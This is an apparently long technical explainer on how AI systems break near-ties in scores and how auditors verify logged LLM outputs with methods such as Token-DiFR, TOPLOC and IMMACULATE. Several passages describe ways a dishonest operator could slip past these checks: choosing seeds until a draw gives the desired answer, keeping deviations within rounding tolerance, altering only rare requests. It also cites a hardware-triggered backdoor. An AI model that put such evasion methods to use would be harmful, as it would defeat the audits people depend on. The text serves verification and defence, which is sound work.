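Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same problem as best-arm identification. The "arms" are those of slot machines with unknown average payouts. In 2002, Even-Dar et al., in *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes*, considered how many samples it takes to find an arm within w of the best, with a probability of failure of at most q. For n arms, they showed that a total proportional to

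(n / w²) × ln(1/q)

is enough. The simple method of sampling every arm equally comes with a bound that has ln(n/q) in place of ln(1/q). For 1,000 arms and a 5% risk of failure, the two logarithms are about 3.0 and 9.9. In the later version of this work, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, note that their bound matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. No cleverer method can therefore avoid the cost of a small w in general.

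A cleverer method can stop early when the gap turns out to be large. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) distinguishes two settings. With fixed confidence, the procedure keeps sampling until its risk of error is below a chosen limit. With a fixed budget, it stops after a set number of samples and tries to minimize that risk. The paper's fixed-confidence method divides the samples so that all possible wrong decisions become equally likely, and stops as soon as it can. Theorists are still refining the minimum number of samples needed for particular sets of arms. *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture* (Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto, 2026) addresses a 2016 conjecture on this question.

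A deployed system needs a limit on the number of samples it takes, because a fixed-confidence procedure with no indifference zone may never stop if two options are exactly equal. Checking after every sample whether the lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors doesn't solve this, since chance alone will eventually produce such a lead between equal options. A procedure that checks repeatedly needs a stricter threshold.

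### Why some jump is unavoidable

All these methods still pick one option, and a small change in the scores can change which one. There is a short proof that no rule can prevent this entirely.

If a rule assigns one option to every point in a connected range of scores and uses at least two options, it must jump from one option to another somewhere in the range. A range is connected here if an unbroken path inside it joins any two of its points. To find a jump, we choose two points with different options and draw a path between them. The option at the path's midpoint differs from the option at one or both ends, so we can keep a half whose ends have different options. Repeating this step gives shorter and shorter stretches of path, which close in on a single point. Every neighbourhood of that point, however small, contains points with different options, so the rule jumps there.

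Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove this for classifiers in another way. If a classifier's label never changed abruptly, every input would share its label with all inputs in some neighbourhood around it. The labels would then split the input space into separate open regions, which is impossible if the space is connected. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) applies the same reasoning to image recognition.

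The proof does not depend on how the rule works, so it applies to a neural network, an argmax or a committee of experts. Computers store scores with gaps between them, so the halving ends at two neighbouring stored scores that still lead to different options.

A system can avoid this only by dropping one of the assumptions, either by always picking the same option or by making its action continuous. For example, the expense system could pay nothing when "reject" leads by 0.05 or more, the full claim when "approve" leads by 0.05 or more, and a smoothly increasing share in between. This works for payments but not for a choice between two tools or two diagnoses.

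A system can partly avoid the problem by returning more than one label. Zhou and colleagues show that any robust version of a classifier with two or more labels must return several labels for some inputs. In their example, a classifier gives one label to numbers up to zero and another to numbers above zero, and its closest robust version returns both labels at zero. But a program still has to act on that answer. If it treats "both" as a third option, the proof applies to the three options and there is still a jump.

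### Buridan's Principle

A near-tie can affect how long a decision takes as well as which option wins. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) states that a discrete decision based on a continuous range of inputs "cannot be made within a bounded length of time". The principle is named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, who is associated with the story of a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

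The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the donkey starts at position x between them. A(t, x) is its position at time t. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(t, 0) = 0 and A(t, 1) = 1. If A(t, x) changes continuously with x, it must take every value between 0 and 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Some starting positions therefore leave the donkey between the bales at time t. This is true for every t, including times long enough for the donkey to starve.

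The argument assumes a connected range of inputs, at least two separate outcomes, and a device whose state at any fixed time depends continuously on how it started. Only the continuity assumption is open to dispute. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, first written in 1976, Lamport and Palais (2017) point out that continuity follows from known theorems for many systems described by ordinary differential equations, but they know of no general theorem for partial differential equations. No experiment could show that a decision time has no upper limit. In practice, the argument implies that a decision will occasionally take much longer than usual.

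The two results can both hold, even though one proves that the final choice jumps and the other assumes continuity. In a simple circuit, for example, the voltage starts at v and grows as v × eᵗ until it reaches +1 or −1, where it stays. It gets there in time ln(1/|v|), which is 4.6 for a start of 0.01 and 9.2 for a start of 0.0001. At any fixed time, the voltage depends continuously on v, but the final voltage jumps from −1 to +1 as v passes zero. If v is exactly zero, the voltage never reaches either value.

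Lamport argues that two common proposals for avoiding the delay don't work. One is to set a default for hard cases, but a driver who stops at a railway crossing whenever he can't tell whether he has time to cross still has to decide whether he can tell. The other is to add random noise, which would knock a ball off a knife edge. Noise does prevent anyone from balancing the ball deliberately, but if the ball starts in a random position, noise is as likely to keep it up as to make it fall.

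Giving the circuit more time makes it more likely to decide. If its starting voltage is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance that it is still undecided after time t is e⁻ᵗ, or 0.7% at t = 5 and 0.005% at t = 10.

### What a clocked computer avoids

A digital computer compares 18.05 with 17.95 in a fixed number of steps, so the comparison always finishes, even for an exact tie. Its clock ensures that it reads a memory cell only after the voltage has settled into the range for 0 or the range for 1. A small change in either number can still switch the choice.

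The problem moves to the points where outside signals enter. Lamport gives the example of a device that sets a flag when it needs the computer's attention. The device doesn't share the computer's clock, so the computer may check the flag while the flag is changing. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, a wire may then carry 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. Designers allow extra time for the voltage to settle. For example, the computer can respond three instructions later, when the voltage is almost certainly stable. Converting video and other analog input to digital raises a similar problem.

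A language-model server has such inputs too. When requests from two users arrive at almost the same moment, the hardware has to put one first. That order can determine which batch each request joins, and therefore how the server rounds that request's scores.

A program that keeps computing digits until two scores differ can bring the delay back, because it never stops if the scores are equal. It needs a limit and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit.

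### Where each rule puts the jump

The decision has to jump from one option to the other somewhere, so choosing a tie rule mostly means choosing where. Suppose the score for "reject" stays at 18.00 while the score for "approve" moves between 17.88 and 18.12 as an employee edits a claim. "Reject" comes first in the list of options, and the system treats any lead below 0.05 as a near-tie. The columns show the lead of "approve" over "reject".

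| Rule | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, list order for exact ties | Reject | Reject | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| Bins 0.1 wide, then list order | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| Random choice at near-ties | Reject | Draw | Draw | Draw | Approve |
| Keep the earlier choice, lead rising | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Approve |
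| Keep the earlier choice, lead falling | Reject | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Compute further | Reject | Reject | Backup rule | Approve | Approve |
| Cautious default ("reject") | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| Ask a person | Reject | Ask | Ask | Ask | Approve |

**Fixed order** leaves the jump at zero. It requires no extra work and is repeatable whenever the scores are, but it is biased toward whichever option comes first. If 1% of 10,000 claims end in exact ties, the system rejects all 100. In a system that picks suppliers from an alphabetical list, a supplier could exploit the rule by choosing a name that sorts near the top. Shuffling the list for each request removes most of this bias. To keep the result repeatable, the software can calculate the shuffle from the claim number and a secret key.

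**Rounding into bins** moves the jump to a bin edge, so the lead needed to change the decision depends on the level of both scores. With "reject" at 18.00, "approve" needs a lead of about 0.05. With "reject" at 18.04 it needs 0.01, and with "reject" at 18.06 it needs 0.09. Binning takes little compute, but it creates more ties for the list order to decide, which increases the bias and the reward for exploiting it. It also failed to make two number formats agree in the TinyLlama experiment. The other rules are better at everything binning is meant to do.

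**Random choice** creates two jumps in the chance of approval, from 0 to 50% at a lead of −0.05 and from 50% to 100% at +0.05. Over many near-tied claims, the draws select each option about equally often, but they are repeatable only if the system stores the seed. An employee can also resubmit a claim to get another draw, and three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one approval. Calculating the draw from the claim number and a secret key prevents this if a resubmitted claim keeps its number. Each claim then has one fixed jump, at −0.05 if its draw is "approve" and at +0.05 if not. The system could instead raise the chance of approval smoothly across the range. This removes the jumps in probability, but each draw still selects one option or the other.

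**Keeping the earlier choice** until a rival leads by 0.05 moves the switching point to +0.05 when one option's lead over the other is rising and to −0.05 when it is falling. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching on and off constantly. It suits an agent that keeps reconsidering the same plan, because errors of up to 0.05 in the margin can't make the agent switch back and forth. But the same scores can now give different choices, so anyone reproducing a choice needs to know the previous one. The rule also favors whichever option was chosen first. An employee could get a strong claim approved, then edit it until "reject" leads by 0.04, and it would stay approved. The system also needs a separate rule for making the first choice.

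**Computing further** means recalculating the margin more accurately when the quick calculation puts it between −0.05 and +0.05. The choice then changes where the more accurate margin crosses zero. The cutoffs at ±0.05 don't affect the choice if the errors in the quick and careful margins together stay below 0.05, because both calculations then favor the same option at the cutoffs. This rule has the least bias of all, and most requests need no extra calculation. However, it is only as repeatable as the careful calculation, and someone could slow the service by sending many near-tied requests. The extra calculation also has to address the source of the error, using more bits for rounding error and more samples for an uncertain estimate.

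**A cautious default** refuses a claim unless "approve" leads by at least 0.05 nat, so the decision jumps at that lead. It takes little compute, and it deliberately favours refusal because it assumes that paying a bad claim is worse than refusing a good one. If that is the reason, 0.05 is far too small, because at that lead the model gives "approve" only 51% of the probability shared by the two options. If a wrong payment is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, and the probabilities are reliable, the system should approve only above 90%, which takes a lead of about 2.2 nats. People can exploit a default by creating doubt. For instance, if a filter hides posts whenever it is unsure, someone can get a rival's post hidden by making the case look unclear.

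**Asking a person** about near-ties replaces the single boundary between approving and rejecting with two, one between approving and asking and one between asking and rejecting. If the cutoff for review is a lead of 0.05, a claim with a lead of 0.049 goes to a reviewer and one with 0.051 is approved automatically, so a rounding difference can change who decides. Adding a second zone around each boundary would only move the boundaries.

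Asking a reviewer can still make the jump at the zone's boundary less harmful if the zone is wide. If the boundary is at a lead of 0.05, the model is almost evenly split there, so the reviewer may well disagree with the automatic approval given just outside the zone. If the boundary is at a lead of 2.2 and the probabilities are reliable, the reviewer should agree with that approval about nine times in ten, so a flip at the boundary will rarely change the outcome. However, a wider zone sends many more cases to review.

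Human review is the most expensive option, and two reviewers may judge the same claim differently. Storing each answer and reusing it for the same claim makes the result repeatable. The system also needs a deadline and a default decision if nobody replies in time, since a reviewer may take arbitrarily long to decide. An employee who learns how the scores work could word a weak claim so that it scores just above the near-tie zone and avoids review.

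### Fredkin's paradox

Computing further and asking a person both put the most effort into the closest choices. The physicist Edward Fredkin pointed out that the more equally attractive two options are, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. People also seem to take longest over the closest choices. Lamport mentions two psychological models in which the time to choose grows without limit as the options approach equality.

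Collecting more ratings helps little with the two drafts whose true gap is 0.02 points on a ten-point scale. A coin toss picks the worse draft half the time, for an average loss of 0.01 points. With 100 ratings per draft, the chance of picking the worse one is 39%, and the average loss is 0.0078 points. With 4,800 per draft, the average loss is 0.0005 points, so the extra 9,400 ratings reduce it by less than a hundredth of a point. Each time the true gap halves, reaching the same confidence takes four times as many ratings, and the largest possible reduction in average loss is half as big.

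The usual reply to Fredkin is to limit deliberation according to what is at stake. But working out how much to deliberate is itself deliberation, which also needs a limit, and so on. Anyone who tries to find the perfect amount of effort for every choice faces this regress. A designer can avoid it by setting one limit in advance for a whole class of choices, without knowing how close the options are in any of them.

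For two options with normally distributed errors, the average loss is largest, at about 0.17 standard errors, when the true gap is about 0.75 standard errors. With 100 ratings per draft, the average loss can't exceed 0.012 points, whatever the true gap is. If that loss is acceptable, the assistant can stop at 100 ratings every time and use a simple rule to choose between drafts that are still close.

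The same reasoning applies to asking a person to review a decision. Suppose a review costs $6, a wrong decision costs the amount of the claim, the system is wrong half the time at near-ties, and the reviewer is always right. A review then saves half the claim on average, so it is worthwhile only for claims above $12. The limit would be higher if reviewers made mistakes. It is also another boundary, and an employee could stay below it by splitting a large claim into small ones.

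These calculations assume that the scores and costs include everything that matters. Two drafts with nearly equal ratings could still have very different consequences, in which case the close ratings don't justify choosing between them without further evaluation.

### Choosing a rule

| Situation | Rule | Where the choice jumps | What to set or store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding caused the near-tie, and a careful calculation is affordable | Compute further | At zero in the careful margin | A time limit and a backup rule |
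| The scores are averages of samples | Sample up to a fixed budget, then take the higher average | At zero in the final averages | The smallest difference that matters |
| Little is at stake and either option will do | Highest score, with a list shuffled by secret key for exact ties | At zero | The key and the method of shuffling |
| Equally good applicants compete for one place | Random choice | At the edges of the near-tie range | The seed, and a ban on repeat entries |
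| An agent keeps returning to the same choice | Keep the earlier choice | At a set lead in either direction | The previous choice |
| One mistake is much worse than the other | Cautious default | At the lead where the expected costs balance | The cost of each mistake |
| Much is at stake and a competent reviewer has time | Ask a person | Between asking and deciding | A deadline, a default and the reviewer's answer |

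## Auditing recorded choices when exact replay fails

Suppose an employee disputes a rejected expense claim, and when an auditor runs the logged request again, the system approves it. The scores for approving and rejecting may have been so close that rounding decided between them, the software may have had a fault that day, or the operator may have been running a different model from the one it named. The changed answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the auditor has to find out how far apart the scores were and whether other choices in the log also change when rerun.

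### When a replay can settle the question

Replay gives a clear answer only if the system is repeatable and the auditor can recreate its conditions. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service designed for outside checking, treats the output as a function of the model, hardware architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings. Two runs that share all five must produce identical outputs, so an auditor can settle a dispute by checking whether the outputs match. Even a single different token must then come from a fault, a wrong log entry or a different model, not from harmless rounding.

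A guarantee of determinism has to cover everything the server may change between runs. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic only if every execution with the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and sampler state gives bit-identical logits at every position. Its tests vary the batch size, the size of the pieces in which the server processes a long prompt, and the reuse of stored results from earlier requests. Batch-invariant kernels deal only with changes in batch size.

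Many audits can't meet the conditions for exact replay. The GPU type may no longer be in service, the provider may not share its software, or the server may never have produced repeatable results. The auditor then needs a statistical test that compares the differences between the recorded and replayed results with those that honestly run systems produce.

### What to record

The operator has to save the evidence when the system makes the choice, because much of it is impossible to recover later.

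| Item | What an auditor can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights, including any quantized version | Whether the replay uses the same model |
| Versions of the engine, drivers and kernels | Whether an update or a known fault could explain a difference |
| GPU type and count, number format and batch size | Whether exact replay is possible, and if not, how much variation to expect |
| Input as token numbers, including the system prompt | Whether the replay starts from the same text |
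| Seed, sampling method, temperature and trimming limits | Which token the draw should have picked |
| Output as token numbers | Where the replay first differs |
| Leading scores, margin and tie rule | Whether the original choice was a near-tie, and how the software should have resolved it |
| Chosen experts, in a mixture-of-experts model | Whether a change of route came before the change of token |

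(A hash is a short number computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the number.)

The recorded margin comes from the operator, so the auditor should compare it with a recomputed one. If the logged margin is 0.02 and the recomputed margin is 3, the weights, the input or the log entry is probably wrong. If the log also records the expert routes, the auditor can force the replay to use the original experts, as Rollout Routing Replay does in training, and see whether it produces the original token. If it does, a routing flip explains the changed choice.

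Without the input's exact token IDs, an auditor can easily mistake the effect of a different prompt for the effect of compression. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared five public Llama 3.1 8B services with the researchers' own BF16 copy, using greedy decoding and about 500,000 tokens per service. Three services diverged from the BF16 copy more than the researchers' FP8 copy did. Two of those three used an older chat format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

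Some serving methods need extra log entries. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the log for one common version must show whether the main model accepted each token, replaced it, or added it after accepting all the proposals. The auditor has to repeat a different calculation in each case.

These records take little space. The five leading tokens and their FP32 scores need 40 bytes per position. By comparison, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that storing the full last internal vector would take 8,192 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B.

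Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 will require providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The general requirements cover purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but they don't mention seeds, number formats or scores. A log might therefore satisfy both articles and still be useless for a replay.

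### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR (short for "token divergence from reference") for text sampled with the Gumbel-max method, which adds seeded noise to the logits and picks the highest total. It works as follows:

1. The client and the provider agree on a seed.
2. The provider generates the text in the usual way and returns the tokens.
3. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model once over the prompt and the returned text, using teacher forcing, to get logits for every position.
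4. The auditor recreates the noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logits. The token with the highest total is the one the auditor's copy would have picked.
5. At each position, the auditor computes the gap between that token and the provider's token.
6. The auditor caps very large gaps and averages over many positions.
7. If the average is above a threshold set from honest runs, the provider fails the test.

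In symbols, let *v* be the auditor's token, *c* the token the provider claims to have sampled, z the auditor's logits, g the noise and T the temperature. Then

gap = [z(v) + T g(v)] − [z(c) + T g(c)].

The gap is zero when the tokens match and positive otherwise. This calculation multiplies the noise by T, while the earlier description of Gumbel-max divided the logits by T. Both versions pick the same token, but multiplying the noise keeps the gap in the units of the logits. If top-k or top-p trimming removes the provider's token from the auditor's draw, the gap counts as infinite until the auditor caps it.

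The method adds almost no work for the provider. Auditing a text also takes less GPU time than generating it, because a GPU typically processes the tokens of a finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new ones.

The seed should be fixed before the provider sees the result. Otherwise, an operator who wants to reject a claim could try different seeds until the draw gives "reject". If the model gives that option a probability of 10%, this takes ten attempts on average, and the recorded seed would still pass the test.

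### A gap of 0.03 and a gap of 3.1

Suppose the log contains "reject", but the auditor's totals at a temperature of 1 are 17.88 for "approve" and 17.85 for "reject", a gap of 0.03. Rounding two logits between 16 and 32 to BF16 can change their difference by up to 0.125. Final rounding alone could therefore explain the recorded choice, which is consistent with a near-tie.

In another entry, the auditor's total for "approve" is again 17.88, but "reject" has only 14.78. The gap of 3.1 is about 25 times what final rounding can explain, so the two options were not nearly tied.

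But a gap of 3.1 isn't proof of a fault either, because an honest run can produce one. Karvonen and colleagues ran the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly on one A100 and checked it on an H200. About 1% of the gaps were above 0.61 and 0.1% were above 4.02, so between one and ten tokens per thousand had a gap above 3.1. An honest reply of 1,000 tokens would normally contain at least one. When the provider used the same H200 setup as the auditor, fewer than one token in 100,000 had a gap that large. With matching setups, a gap of 3.1 on a disputed claim would therefore be a good reason to look for a fault.

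Near-ties at the top-p cut-off, which the experiments set at 0.95, probably cause some of the large gaps in honest runs. Suppose a token has the highest total, but rounding pushes it just outside the kept group on the provider's machine and not on the auditor's. The provider then picks the token with the next-highest total, which could be 3.1 behind. The reverse case, in which the provider's token fell outside the auditor's group, occurred for 0.11% of tokens in the A100 run. An auditor should check whether either token was close to the cut-off before treating a large gap as a fault. Routing flips are another possible cause in this model.

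### Calibration and thresholds

The auditor has to decide which configurations count as honest, run the model on them, and record the resulting gaps. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three models with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. They checked every run against the engine vLLM on one H200 in BF16. These are their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Provider's configuration | Tokens that matched | Average gap | Gap exceeded by 0.1% of tokens |
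|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the auditor's | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| One A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Hugging Face software on an H200 | 95% | 0.06 | 5.24 |
| Key-value cache in FP8 | 96% | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 93% | 0.05 | 3.07 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 | 6.70 |

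The first five rows show honest configurations, meaning that the provider runs the advertised model in the advertised format. The researchers report that over 98% of tokens matched between provider and auditor. That is true for the two smaller models, where about 99% matched in every honest configuration, but not for every row of this table.

A high match rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even with the wrong seed, 85% of tokens matched, because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain whatever the noise is. The useful range for this model is therefore about 85% to 100%. The size of the gaps adds information that a count of matches leaves out.

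Averaging over many tokens makes small differences easier to detect. On one A100, the gaps had an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The average of 300 independent gaps would then have a standard error of about 0.014, which puts the 4-bit average of 0.05 about two standard errors above 0.02. With 3,000 tokens, it is about six standard errors above. Capping the rare large gaps reduces the spread, and in some of the experiments a well-chosen cap cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

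Karvonen and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch from the faulty configuration gets a higher average than a randomly chosen honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit weights, the AUC exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens. With at most 1% false alarms allowed, the corresponding figure was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. Before accusing a provider, an auditor should use the stricter measure and the longer sample.

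Each batch contained tokens from many different answers. A single 300-token reply may be mostly routine text with few close choices, so it could provide much weaker evidence than a batch. Token-DiFR is therefore better for testing a deployment than a single disputed answer.

### Weaker results when the hardware differs

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, adding other GPUs and engines to the honest group hardly affected detection. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it made some misconfigurations much harder to detect. When provider and auditor used the same H200 setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every misconfiguration in the tests. When the honest group also included A100 and multi-GPU runs, the test still detected 4-bit weights and wrong seeds, but it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens. Adding the Hugging Face runs made the FP8 cache hard to detect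 too.

The table suggests that GPU type alone does not explain the variation. Four A100s produced almost the same gaps as four H200s, and only the single A100 stood out. Karvonen and colleagues could not determine whether the variation comes from the model's expert routing or from details of the software.

The main honest group excludes the Hugging Face runs because their gaps were as large as those from an FP8 cache. Excluding them is a policy decision, since the honest Hugging Face run had a higher average gap than the 4-bit model. An auditor who accepts this run as normal will have trouble objecting to 4-bit weights based on the average gap alone.

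The paper suggests a simpler way to set the threshold. The auditor picks one reference setup, adds a disturbance that users would tolerate, such as an FP8 cache, and flags any provider whose gaps are larger than those the disturbance produces. The auditor then doesn't need to test every GPU a provider might own.

Averages can also hide rare faults. The researchers simulated a sampler that ignored the scores for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not distinguish runs with this fault from honest runs, but a second statistic that kept only the largest gaps separated them perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor looking for sampling faults, like the one that dropped Claude's most probable token, should compute both statistics.

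### Fingerprints of the internal vectors

Comparing tokens misses any error too small to change the choice. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, compares the vectors inside the model, which change with every error. The provider and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same random projection, which compresses a vector of several thousand numbers to a much shorter one (between 1 and 64 numbers in the tests). The provider sends its compressed vector, and the auditor computes its own and measures the distance between the two. Random projections approximately preserve distances, so vectors that were far apart normally stay far apart.

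For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this test detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens and the FP8 cache from about 16 tokens. The test needed more data when the two sides used different hardware. To detect the FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.9999, the provider had to send an average of 0.375 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, but 30 bytes per token when the provider used an A100.

TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, instead records the 128 largest entries of the last internal vector once every 32 tokens. Large entries are easier to reproduce. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, 99.5% of the top 128 entries had the same exponent when recomputed, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 entries. The provider packs the positions and values into 258 bytes. The auditor rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the fraction bits differ too much among the entries whose exponents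 match.

These thresholds left a clear margin in the tests. Honest runs on different GPUs and attention kernels had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while runs with a secretly altered system prompt had at least 67. Ong and colleagues report 100% detection of changed models, prompts and precision, but their precision test compared BF16 with FP32. They found a much smaller difference between FP8 and BF16, which they expect to detect reliably only when both sides use the same hardware and attention kernel. Slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes are also hard to detect.

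Neither kind of fingerprint covers sampling. An operator who wants to reject a claim can write "reject" into the text, run the correct model over it and send genuine fingerprints. The fingerprints would match because they show only that the vectors belong to the text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes one solution, used for a model trained with the help of computers that its developers did not control. The developers combined TOPLOC with separate checks on the sampling and the data. They could check just a random selection of the work, because contributors didn't know which parts would be checked and lost rewards if a check failed.

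### Tests that use only the answers

Token-DiFR and the fingerprints all require the auditor to have the model's weights. For a closed model, outsiders can usually examine only what the service returns.

Model equality testing compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from the reference weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that the test needed an average of ten answers per prompt and had a median power of 77.4% across a range of distortions, meaning it detected the typical distortion about three times in four. Without reference weights, the test can only compare a service with its own earlier answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a different test, which uses a service the auditor trusts, such as the model developer's own, as the reference instead of the weights and needs at most a few hundred output tokens.

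Log-probabilities make such tests much more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the single letter "x", asked for one token of output, and recorded the log-probabilities of the leading tokens. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate, so the team averaged repeated measurements from each of two periods and compared the averages. They estimated how large a difference chance could produce by shuffling the measurements between the periods. In tests on altered models, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

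The researchers monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed a change. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and only 23% of the services they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Auditors can use it mainly to date changes. If a service changed between the disputed choice and the replay, a different answer is poor evidence that the original was wrong.

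A dishonest provider may also be able to adjust a model's settings to pass tests on distributions. Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model to 4 bits, which lowered the average log-probability of its tokens, and then lowered the temperature until the average returned to normal. A test based on that average did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression, because the fixed seed determines nearly every token.

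### IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor check a closed model without seeing its weights, but the provider has to do more. The provider first publishes a hash of a full-precision reference model. For every request, it logs the logits at each discrete choice, including expert routing, and returns a hash of this log with the answer. A shorter version of the log records only which options the system kept. The auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and asks for proof only after receiving the answers.

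To produce the proof, the provider reruns the request on the reference model, forcing it to make the same choices as the original run. The provider then computes the total variation between the two runs' probabilities at each step. For Llama 3 70B, the total variation exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps for honest BF16 runs, 1.7% for FP8 runs and 11% when the provider substituted an 8-billion-parameter model. The auditor flags an answer if the total variation exceeds a preset limit at too many steps.

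Single answers are still hard to judge. The test flagged 42% to 99% of answers from substituted models, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers generated in FP8, depending on the model and questions. Guo and colleagues address this by auditing many requests. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of those, each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. After 3,000 audits, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. To protect honest providers, their procedure tolerates three flags a day. This lowers the chance of detection to about 35% a day, but it remains close to certain over a month.

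Logging reduced throughput by 1% or less. Proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as normal generation, which is practical only because they are rare. The prototype produced them inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so an auditor would have to trust that hardware. The estimated false-alarm rate, below one in 100,000, comes from a curve fitted to far fewer than 100,000 answers.

The method also assumes that the provider cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests. An operator who altered one request in 10,000, for example to reject a particular employee's claims, would usually escape detection, because 3,000 random audits have only a 26% chance of including an altered request.

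| Test | What the provider supplies | What the auditor also needs | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Tokens, seed and sampling method | The weights | Changes whose gaps look like those of honest runs |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed vectors | The weights | Tokens that the sampler did not pick |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The weights | Tokens that the sampler did not pick, and slight changes to weights or prompt |
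| Model equality testing | Ordinary answers | Reference weights or earlier answers | Whether one particular choice was right |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | Earlier measurements | The cause of a change |
| IMMACULATE | Hashes, logs and proofs | Limits set in advance | Changes to a small share of requests |

### Deviations that look like rounding

All these tests have to accept the variation between honest runs, so a deviation that stays within that range can pass. More data helps only when the deviation shifts some statistic outside the range. In the Qwen3-30B-A3B results, a temperature of 1.1 produced smaller gaps than honest runs on four GPUs, so no threshold on the average gap could catch it without also failing those honest runs.

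This limit also applies to cryptographic proofs for ordinary floating-point systems. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary processor, but the provider proves only that it stays below public thresholds for the share of computation outside a numerical tolerance and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule.

A dishonest operator could exploit this tolerance by rejecting every claim on which the two totals are within 0.03 of each other, since each rejection would look like rounding. The pattern could still expose the operator, because rounding should turn about as many approvals into rejections as the reverse. If 20 replayed near-ties differ from the log and the log has "reject" in all 20, balanced errors would produce that result only about one time in a million. The cause may still be innocent. If the system stores scores in BF16 and "reject"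 comes first in its list, exact ties will all go to "reject". The auditor can check this only if the log includes the stored scores and the tie rule.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can alter a model so that it labels chosen inputs differently on different GPUs. A correct answer on the auditor's own GPU therefore doesn't show that the deployed system gives the same answer. The auditor has to test on every GPU type the service uses, with the deployed weights, number format and software. For a disputed claim, the auditor should start with the GPU type named in the log.

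## Predicting and steering a system whose choices can jump

A short proof supports the view that if two options score almost the same, either one should do, so an owner might doubt that near-ties need rules, records and audits. However, the proof depends on what the score measures.

### How much a wrong choice can cost

Suppose every computed score s is within e of the option's true value v. Let *a* be the option the system picks and *b* the option with the highest true value. The system picked *a*, so s(a) is at least as high as s(b). Therefore

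v(a) ≥ s(a) − e ≥ s(b) − e ≥ v(b) − 2e.

If every score is within e of its true value, the true score of the chosen option is at most 2e below the best one. This holds for any number of options and any way of breaking exact ties. For example, if scores are accurate to within 0.001, a flip can lower the true score of the chosen option by at most 0.002.

The limit depends on e covering the whole difference between the score and the true value. Rounding is only one part of that difference, and the rest comes from whatever the score leaves out. If rounding contributes at most e and omissions at most m, the limit becomes 2(e + m), and m can be far larger than e. A language model's logits are even further from measuring value, because they indicate which token is likely to come next. Of two tokens with nearly equal logits, one can name a harmless tool and the other a dangerous one.

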